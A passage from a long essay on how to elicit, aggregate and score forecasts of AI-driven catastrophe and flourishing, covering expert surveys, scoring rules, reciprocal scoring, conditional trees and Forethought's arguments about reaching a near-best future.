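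Another question at the event better isolates the effect of the sample. It asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. All three groups saw the same statement, so these large gaps must come mainly from who answered and when. The question about the probability of extinction doesn't allow this comparison because its wording and format had also changed.

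### Is 23% a probability?

Even the people who run a survey can misinterpret its results. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts from over 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

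The institute asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had not asked how likely each scenario was.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a scenario can be the closest match without having come true. If AI has cured cancers by 2030 but writes dull novels, panellists may still find the rapid scenario closer than the others. The reader also objected that the answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

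One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress and the rest will choose the other two scenarios. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress, while the second sees a 23% chance. At best, the figure is the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose rapid progress.

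The replies were mostly concessions. A member of the institute's staff promised to add the "closest match" qualification. One forecaster had first defended the reported figure as a probability, but then accepted that they had misread the question and took their mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Another participant had thought that leaving out the qualification was only slightly inaccurate. The institute later changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

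The objection about vote shares was right, and the corrected sentence is a much weaker claim. The institute could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose a given scenario. A question about flourishing, such as "what share of experts in 2050 will say that humanity is flourishing?", would have the same problem, and the answer would also depend on who those experts are.

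### Combining many answers into one

After forecasters give their estimates, someone has to summarise them. Suppose three forecasters each divide 100% among flourishing, catastrophe and everything in between, and each gives 80% to a different outcome.

| | Flourishing | In between | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
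| Third forecaster | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Geometric mean | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 30%, because in each column two of the three forecasters gave 10%. A headline quoting them would suggest experts think every outcome is unlikely. The means add up to 100%, but they make the forecasters look undecided when all three are fairly sure of their answers. It is better to publish the individual answers, or at least their spread, next to any average.

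The geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes a root (the cube root for three answers). Analysts sometimes prefer it for small risks, because one very high answer affects it less than it affects the ordinary mean. If three people put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 50%, the mean is 17%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 1.7%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the institute's 2022 tournament, therefore excludes zeros from its geometric means. This avoids the problem but ignores the forecasters who were most confident that nothing would happen.

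When an estimate comes from the chain rule, the order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% and the chance of flourishing if it is avoided at 10%, while another puts them at 10% and 80%. Their overall chances of flourishing are 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, with a mean of 37%. If an analyst averages each factor first, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 55% and the chance of flourishing after that is 45%, which multiply to about 25%. Averaging first ignores that the forecaster who is more hopeful about avoiding catastrophe is also more hopeful about what follows, so the analyst should calculate each forecaster's overall probability before averaging.

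### Borrowing a method from research on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

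For every risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech gives the full definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. In terms of deaths, "negligible" and "minor" harm involve none, "substantial" harm involves 1 to 99, "severe" harm up to 1 million, and "catastrophic" harm more than that, up to a threat to humanity's existence.

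Spreading the points lets an expert express both a large chance of moderate harm and a small chance of disaster, which isn't possible with a single rating. The written definitions also make the labels less vague, but "catastrophic" still covers both a financial loss of $100 billion and permanent worldwide dictatorship, which many people would consider far worse.

Under business as usual, the experts gave catastrophic harm a mean probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the experts never judged the risks jointly and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, AI-designed germs could belong to both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

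Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the options offered, may also have raised the figures. An even spread over five levels would put 20% on catastrophic harm. If 30% of every answer came from such a spread, the format would contribute 6 percentage points by itself, which is more than the 5% that remained for all 24 risks even with mitigations. Partition dependence can't account for all the results, because the probabilities differed from risk to risk, and mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. Giving some of the experts a scale with more levels would show how large the effect was.

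A survey of benefits could keep the 100 points, the written definitions and the three rounds, and replace the five levels with a scale that runs in both directions. For humans in 2100, it might look like this:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of most of the future's potential value |
| Clear loss | Life expectancy and average life ratings well below today's, with recovery still possible |
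| About the same | Neither a clear loss nor a clear gain |
| Clear gain | An average life rating of at least 7 and longer, healthier lives |
| Common-sense utopia, for humans | Abundance and wide personal freedom, with no war and very little suffering |

There are two bad levels and two good ones, so spreading probability evenly across them favours neither side. The survey would also need a rule for outcomes that mix good and bad. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the Delphi experts had to use the highest level that applied. The same rule for benefits would put a dictatorship with superb medicine near the top of the scale. It would make more sense to require an outcome to meet every part of a level's definition, and to count permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe if it destroys most of the future's potential.

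Animals and digital minds would need scales of their own. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm to AI systems but told them to adapt the definitions for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers caution that the low ratings don't show the risk is unimportant. The researchers also say the study probably undercounts harm to animals. Five years is too short for most questions about flourishing, but experts would have fewer current trends to guide them if the date were later.

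### A protocol, step by step

A researcher who wants comparable estimates of catastrophe and flourishing from the same people could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the bar, the beings and the horizon before recruiting anyone, and ask separately about humans, animals and digital minds. The horizon can change an answer greatly. The median American in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online study of 395 people, put the chance of human extinction at 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. The question should also say whether people are to assume that someone builds advanced AI.

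2. Randomly divide the sample in two, and ask one half about catastrophe first and the other half about flourishing first. With 100 people in each half and answers that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If flourishing then averages 35% in one half and 25% in the other, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher should report both figures.

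3. Ask each person to divide 100% among the levels of value, with as many good levels as bad ones. For anything below 1%, let people answer in odds as well, and show them what their percentage means as "1 in X". A small group can use a scale with different categories, to measure the pull of the even spread.

4. Check that the answers fit together. Suppose Ana has put 10% on catastrophe and 60% on flourishing, and then says that flourishing has an 80% chance if there is no catastrophe. The chain rule gives 72%, so at least one of her numbers has to change, and she should choose which. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* describes an experiment on such inconsistencies, in which 39 people estimated the chances of two events and of both happening together, in different orders. Its hypothesis was that people make fewer errors about the combination when they have estimated the parts first. Checks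 across dates need more care. The chance that humanity has gone extinct can't fall as the horizon moves from 2100 to 2200, but the chance that it is flourishing can.

5. Collect reasons for the numbers, including an open question at the end for anything the survey missed. In LEAP, one supporter of the moderate scenario relied on the trend in how long a software task AI can complete, while another thought that the scenario was achievable with existing technology. The first can be wrong about the trend. The second may have pictured a different scenario from everyone else, which the percentage alone would never have revealed.

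6. Show people the anonymous answers and reasons of others, and allow them to revise. Keep the first answers too, since some people may move towards the middle simply because it is the middle. Revision can clear up misunderstandings, but it may leave the real disagreements in place, as it did in the institute's 2022 tournament. Participants there had four months for discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

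## How can a forecast be tested if the outcome may never be observed?

A well-designed survey can make estimates clearer and more consistent, but it can't show whether they are accurate. Researchers normally check accuracy by comparing a forecast with the outcome. They may never be able to do this for estimates of extinction or flourishing, so they have looked for substitutes that reward forecasters for something observable sooner.

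### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a well-known example. For a yes-or-no question, it is

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ana believes that two countries have a 70% chance of signing a treaty this year. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and if she hedges and says 50%, it is also 0.25. No other answer does as well as the honest one.

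People don't always respond to such formulas the way the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a related rule and found that telling people about its incentives substantially distorted the beliefs they reported.

*Collective Revelation*, a paper on how to elicit predictions from groups, points out that scoring rules rely on observing the outcome. After human extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid. If a forecaster can be penalised only in worlds where humanity survives, her best answer to a question about extinction is 0%, whatever she believes, because that answer earns a perfect score in every world where anyone can check it.

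A forecast of flourishing has a different problem. A fair verdict could take hundreds of years, because a wonderful century might be followed by a collapse. By then, the values of the people judging it may have changed. They might approve of a world that Ana would have called a disaster, perhaps because a dictatorship had controlled their education, or because they had learned something about morality that she didn't know.

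*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It proposes that forecasters also be scored on how well they predict one another's judgements.

### What a market price would show

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract sells for 30 cents, observers usually conclude that traders see about a 30% chance of the event. This works only if a dollar is worth about as much to traders when the event happens as when it doesn't.

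Ana's estimates show how this can go wrong. Suppose that catastrophe means extinction, which makes money worthless, and that in a flourishing world everyone is so rich that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as in the middling one. To find the prices at which she would be equally happy to buy a contract or keep her money, we multiply each probability by the value of a dollar in that world, then divide each result by their total, 0.252.

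| Outcome | Ana's probability | Value of a dollar | Price of a $1 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 | $0.00 |
| Neither | 18% | 1 | $0.71 |
| Flourishing | 72% | 0.1 | $0.29 |

If all traders were like Ana, market prices would seem to suggest that extinction was impossible and flourishing fairly unlikely. Prices could also overstate the chance of flourishing. If AI took most jobs and a society shared the gains only just widely enough to count as flourishing, some traders might need an extra dollar more than they do now.

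Long waits lower prices too. At 3% interest, a dollar paid in 100 years is worth about 5 cents today, so nobody would pay much more than that for a contract certain to pay a dollar then, unless the market paid interest on their money.

### Predicting the other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two independent teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. As the Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

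Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can converge on answers other than the honest one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two agreements break down if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and expects others who do the work to reach the same answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same weakness in an older method that rewards people for predicting a randomly chosen peer's report, where honesty is one of many stable patterns and uninformative ones can earn people at least as much.

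Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method can fail, and suggest remedies:

- Forecasters who think the other team is biased have a reason to copy the bias. Recruiting people with strong records should make this less likely.
- They may ignore evidence that they think only they have seen. Large teams help. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
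- Friends on opposite teams can agree on an answer in advance, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous or use more than two.

A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. It used ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The 1,284 participants were randomly assigned to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, through reciprocal scoring or by lottery. On the main measure, where lower scores are better, the median was −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a secondary measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but still better than the lottery.

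This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to look for the right answer when there is evidence to find. The participants could look up weather forecasts and recent case numbers, so it is weaker support for using the method on questions where there is little evidence. On flourishing, two teams might share the same assumptions about human nature and both score well because of them. If Ana thought the chance was 72% but expected the other team's median to be 30%, she would expect to score best by answering 30%.

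### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part, the information score, rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

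The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of a large panel will say flourishing is more likely than not, and 30% actually say so. With natural logarithms, the people who said so each score log(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41, while those who gave the other answer each score log(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13.

This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A hopeful person will tend to expect more people to be hopeful than a pessimist does, and so will expect the hopeful answer to be more common than the average prediction. The argument assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differ only in what they have learned since. This may not be true of people whose views on flourishing come from different religions or moral traditions.

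The method can also fail in small groups. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, cites an example with three participants in which honesty is not the best strategy. It also notes that scores have no lower limit. If someone predicts that 0% of participants will choose an answer and one person does, the penalty is infinite, so organisers need to rule out predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

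The organisers never need to know the truth, which is an advantage for questions about flourishing. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that such methods can therefore handle moral questions such as abortion. But the truth serum is mainly meant to elicit honest answers, which can still be wrong. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of whether someone prefers red or white wine, where an honest answer is enough. A forecast of flourishing also has to be accurate. A related method treats the surprisingly common answer as more likely to be true, but this helps only if the people who give it know something the others don't.

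### Leaving the verdict to a later panel

Another approach is to ask experts later whether the event has happened. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast whether more than half of its own members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

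If the institute scores these forecasts by the panel's verdict, it will reward people for predicting what future panellists say. For AGI, the panel's verdict may be close to the truth, since panellists can compare an AI system's work with a professional's. But the verdict could still depend on who has joined the panel by then and how strictly panellists read "every" occupation.

A panel judging whether humanity was flourishing could be much further from the truth. Ben gives flourishing a 9% chance, catastrophe 10% and everything in between 81%. Suppose he thinks a panel would recognise flourishing 90% of the time, but would also wrongly announce it in 20% of the in-between worlds, perhaps because people get used to their society's injustices, and that no panel would exist after a catastrophe. He should then put the chance that a panel announces flourishing at 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 24%,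 and two-thirds of that comes from worlds where the panel is wrong.

Organisers could give the panel a written definition of flourishing and ask only whether the world meets it. This would protect the forecast from changes in values, but the panel would have to ignore any moral progress. For example, a definition written in a society that accepted slavery might not have mentioned slaves.

### Betting on the next survey

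Some markets resolve on what experts say later, so bets can pay out without a long wait, while money still has its usual value. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a play-money market on Manifold, resolves on whether the median answer for "extremely bad" in AI Impacts' next survey is above 5%. In May 2026 the price implied a 69% chance that it would be.

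Traders on this market put much of their effort into interpreting its rules. Some bet against a rise because they assumed the "next" survey was the 2023 one, which had a median of exactly 5%. The market's creator then announced that it would resolve on the 2024 survey. One trader also asked whether the five-way question was the right one, since a question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%. Price changes could therefore reflect new guesses about the rules as well as new views about the survey.

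Even with perfect rules, the market would reward people for predicting what AI researchers say. Its result could also depend on just a few researchers' answers, since the median can jump from 5% to 10%. A similar market on "extremely good" outcomes would be easy to set up, but a correct bet would show only that the trader understood AI researchers.

### Finding earlier events that matter

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change their long-run estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for finding them. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and links it to earlier events that would raise or lower the estimated probability. These events can be causes or just warning signs.

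The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the risk of extinction. They then thought of events that would raise their estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event they chose, they gave the estimate they would hold if it happened. There was a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, "disempowerment" became a list of events such as AI systems freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

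Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects to learn from its answer. If U is the ultimate outcome and c is the earlier event,

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

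where D measures how far the new probability, q, is from the old one, p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind has little value of information (VOI) if the event will almost certainly never happen. People who are already nearly sure of the ultimate answer also have little left to learn, so the researchers divide VOI by the value of learning that answer. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that answering the question should remove on average.

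They compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

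The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding ineffectively, would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Answering it would still leave nearly all the uncertainty. The popular questions are also a weak benchmark, because people don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction.

Another reason for caution is that there were few raters, and many of their estimates were snap judgements. The raters also predicted how events would change their minds, but they may react differently when those events happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once questions begin to resolve in 2030.

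### A small tree for flourishing

The same method could work for good outcomes. Suppose the ultimate question is whether the world will be a common-sense utopia for humans and any digital minds in 2150, and a forecaster gives this a 30% chance. The table shows three events that people could check in 2040. The events and all the numbers are invented.

| Event by 2040 | Chance of the event | Utopia if it happens | Utopia if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
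|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company or government has ever controlled more than half of the world's AI computing power | 60% | 42% | 12% | 9.2% |
| Countries with half of world output have laws against cruelty to AI systems that may be conscious | 20% | 50% | 25% | 3.7% |
| Countries with half of the world's people pay every adult a share of the income from AI | 30% | 44% | 24% | 3.2% |

For the first event, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.091 = 0.056. Learning the ultimate answer would give 0.611, so learning whether the event happened would remove 9.2% of the uncertainty on average. The law against cruelty would raise the forecast more, from 30% to 50%, but the question about it is less informative because the forecaster already expects that the law won't exist. The question about computing power has closer to even odds, and a bad answer would cut the forecast to 12%.

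The events can also form a single path through the tree. If computing power stays divided, the forecast rises from 30% to 42%. If countries then share the income from AI, it might rise to 51%, and if they also protect AI systems, to 65%. If the first step has a 60% chance, the second a 40% chance after the first, and the third a 30% chance after both, the chance of the whole path is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2%.

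In 2040, we could score the forecaster on the three events with the Brier rule and check whether the forecast for 2150 changed as promised. This would show whether the forecaster understood the near future and was consistent, but not whether the forecaster was right about how those events are linked to utopia. For example, a country might pass a law against cruelty to AI systems and never enforce it, and the forecaster might have been wrong to think that such a law matters.

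### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on a guess.

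They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to look at how often similar events have happened. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has ever happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths from AI so far would describe today's technology, while the worry is about future systems. The second way is to deduce the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable model exists for AI.

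We might trust a forecaster's subjective judgement if they had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that we can't tell from an ordinary record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. We would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. They also doubt that it helps to use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, because forecasters may stay close to the medians from earlier tournaments.

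Parts of this argument apply more strongly to flourishing than to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of AGI because nobody agrees on its definition, and there is even less agreement about what a good future is. There have also been mass extinctions of animals, which may be a poor guide, but there has never been a near-best civilisation. Lower bars for flourishing are an exception, because we have long records of life expectancy and income.

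The point about tiny risks applies less to flourishing, unless flourishing means a near-best future. If the probability of flourishing is between 10% and 70%, forecasters can show their skill on other questions in that range. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% and another gives 60% for each of a series of unrelated events that really have a 40% chance. After about 65 events, the first has roughly a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. That skill may still not carry over to forecasts about flourishing.

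A reader who replied to the essay objected that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. The same objection applies to flourishing. A government that speeds up AI because it expects great benefits is relying on an estimate too, even if it never states a number.

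Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to give a probability and also show how much evidence supports it. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so his "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. Similarly, an expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. Belief and Plausibility are both 25% in the first case, but could be 0.1% and 99.7% in the second.

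Ben could describe his view of flourishing in the same way. If he thinks the evidence gives 5% support for it and 30% against it, his Belief is 5% and his Plausibility is 70%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only 9%, but it is less useful to a government because a range that wide could justify almost any policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of nearer events, such as economic impacts and military spending on AI, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The three events in the tree for flourishing are of this kind. If a forecast showed that one company will soon control most of the world's AI computing power, a government could act on it without first agreeing on the chance of utopia.

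## How can the chance of a very good future be built up from its causes?

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a very good future by listing what has to go right, giving each item a probability and combining the probabilities. The answer depends heavily on how many things have to go right and whether they tend to go right together.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future, one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if the crew can send out small boats, only some of which need to arrive. The island's size stands for the range of futures that count as near-best, good navigation for a society that works out what is good and aims at it, and the boats for groups with good values who make deals with everyone else.

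Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few possible futures are near-best, so a society that wasn't aiming for one would probably miss it. That alone doesn't make a near-best future unlikely, because a society might aim for one. Their paper *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

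### Why one mistake could be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future could be the product of several factors, each scored from 0 to 1, in which case a single low score would make the whole value low. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Similarly, someone may have close friends, good physical health and plenty of money, but also severe depression. Without the depression, they would have one of the best lives anyone has today, but with it their life may go little better than an average one.

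One toy model scores a future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034. The best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures score at least half of that, enough to count as "mostly-great".

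The result depends on multiplying the five scores. If the value of the future were their average instead, about 62% of futures would be mostly-great. On the total view, multiplying is clearly right for some factors, since total well-being is the number of beings times their average well-being. It is more debatable for others. For example, people might disagree about whether a world of happy, free clones had lost almost all its value or only a little, depending on how much they care about diversity.

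The number of factors matters just as much. With two factors the average product is 25%, and with ten it is 0.1%. A forecaster who split "diversity" into diversity of cultures and diversity of individuals, and scored both the same way, would halve the average without learning anything about the future. The model explains how a future could do well in most respects and still lose most of its value, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

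### Choices with no safe answer

Whether the island is small depends on how many serious mistakes an advanced society could make. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women came from people's moral beliefs, not a lack of resources. Greater wealth alone would not have ended them. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025, after more than a century of economic growth, it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

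Many past victims helped to end their own mistreatment through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds might not either, because their designers could make them never complain. Giving digital minds full voting rights would have its own risks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

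People who never exist can't complain either. Forethought estimates that the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. On the total view, the smaller population may be an enormous loss, but hardly anyone today regards it as one. The length of lives matters too. A company might create billions of happy digital workers and shut each one down after a single task. On the total view, their brief happiness would be a gain, but on a critical-level view, each life might contain too little well-being to reach the required level, and creating the workers could be worse than not creating them.

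Decisions about space could be even harder to correct, because the first wave of settlement might claim nearly all the resources that civilisation will ever have. If whoever arrives first keeps them, a few people could end up owning most of the accessible universe. Dividing space equally among everyone alive at the time would avoid this, but many owners might waste their share or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of space as a nature reserve, which would lose almost all the potential value if a planet of flourishing people is better than barren rock.

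Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible errors. A broadly free society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might use up its resources too quickly, or accept more suffering than it should. Some of these errors may turn out not to matter, and we can't tell from the list how likely each one is. But for most of these choices, no option looks good on every reasonable moral view, so there is no safe option.

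### Could people and their AI advisers agree on what is good?

Even if few possible futures are very good, a society could still reach one if most of the people with power came to understand what makes a future good and cared enough to pursue it. They would have to be willing to change course when they learn that something is better than the particular goods they already favor, such as helping the poor, and be free to act on that knowledge. Some readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* found this so plausible that they gave even a global dictator a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

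AI advisers are the main reason for optimism. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle their disagreement. An AI adviser might also catch errors in reasoning and think of arguments no human has considered. Forethought suggests that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years of reflection.

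People may not want to follow the results of ethical reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead, but most people would still buy the present. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that most people would probably reject the conclusions of their more reflective selves if those conclusions seemed alien to them. The forum post *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* likewise says it is possible, but very far from guaranteed, that the world will defer to AI moral philosophers.

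Today's wide agreement on health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence that values will converge. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different values can all want them. Those people could still come to disagree as they pursue their values further, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Agreement may also reflect pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

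People might also become more generous as they get richer, since someone who already has everything they want for themselves may as well spend the rest on others. Forethought accepts that this should increase the share of resources spent on altruism, but gives a reason to doubt that the share will exceed half. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Their giving is limited evidence of what people millions of times richer than us would do. But some selfish wishes might never run out, such as a wish for more happy copies of oneself or for more galaxies to own.

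The prospects for agreement also depend on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, careful thinkers might all discover the same facts. But those facts could be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them, and others might avoid learning them for fear of being changed. If realism is false, people with different values may have no reason to converge. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to pick the same experience, from a vast number that nobody has ever had, to agree on what to aim for.

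Forethought concludes that wide convergence is unlikely. The argument is most convincing if a great future requires people to agree on very precise answers. If more kinds of future would count as great than Moorhouse and MacAskill think, people with roughly similar values could reach one while disagreeing about a lot.

### Trade between groups with different values

Even if only some people come to hold good values, they could get much of what they want through trade. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. Bob, who cares a lot about litter, can agree to recycle if Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

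The gains from trade could be enormous in the far future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. If most people don't care about digital minds but could treat them well without giving up much, a minority that does care could pay the majority to do so.

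Forethought considers this the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. It requires several things:

- At least a small share of people must hold good values and use most of their resources to promote them. The essay considers minorities as small as one in a million.
- These people must own something that others want, or have some other bargaining power.
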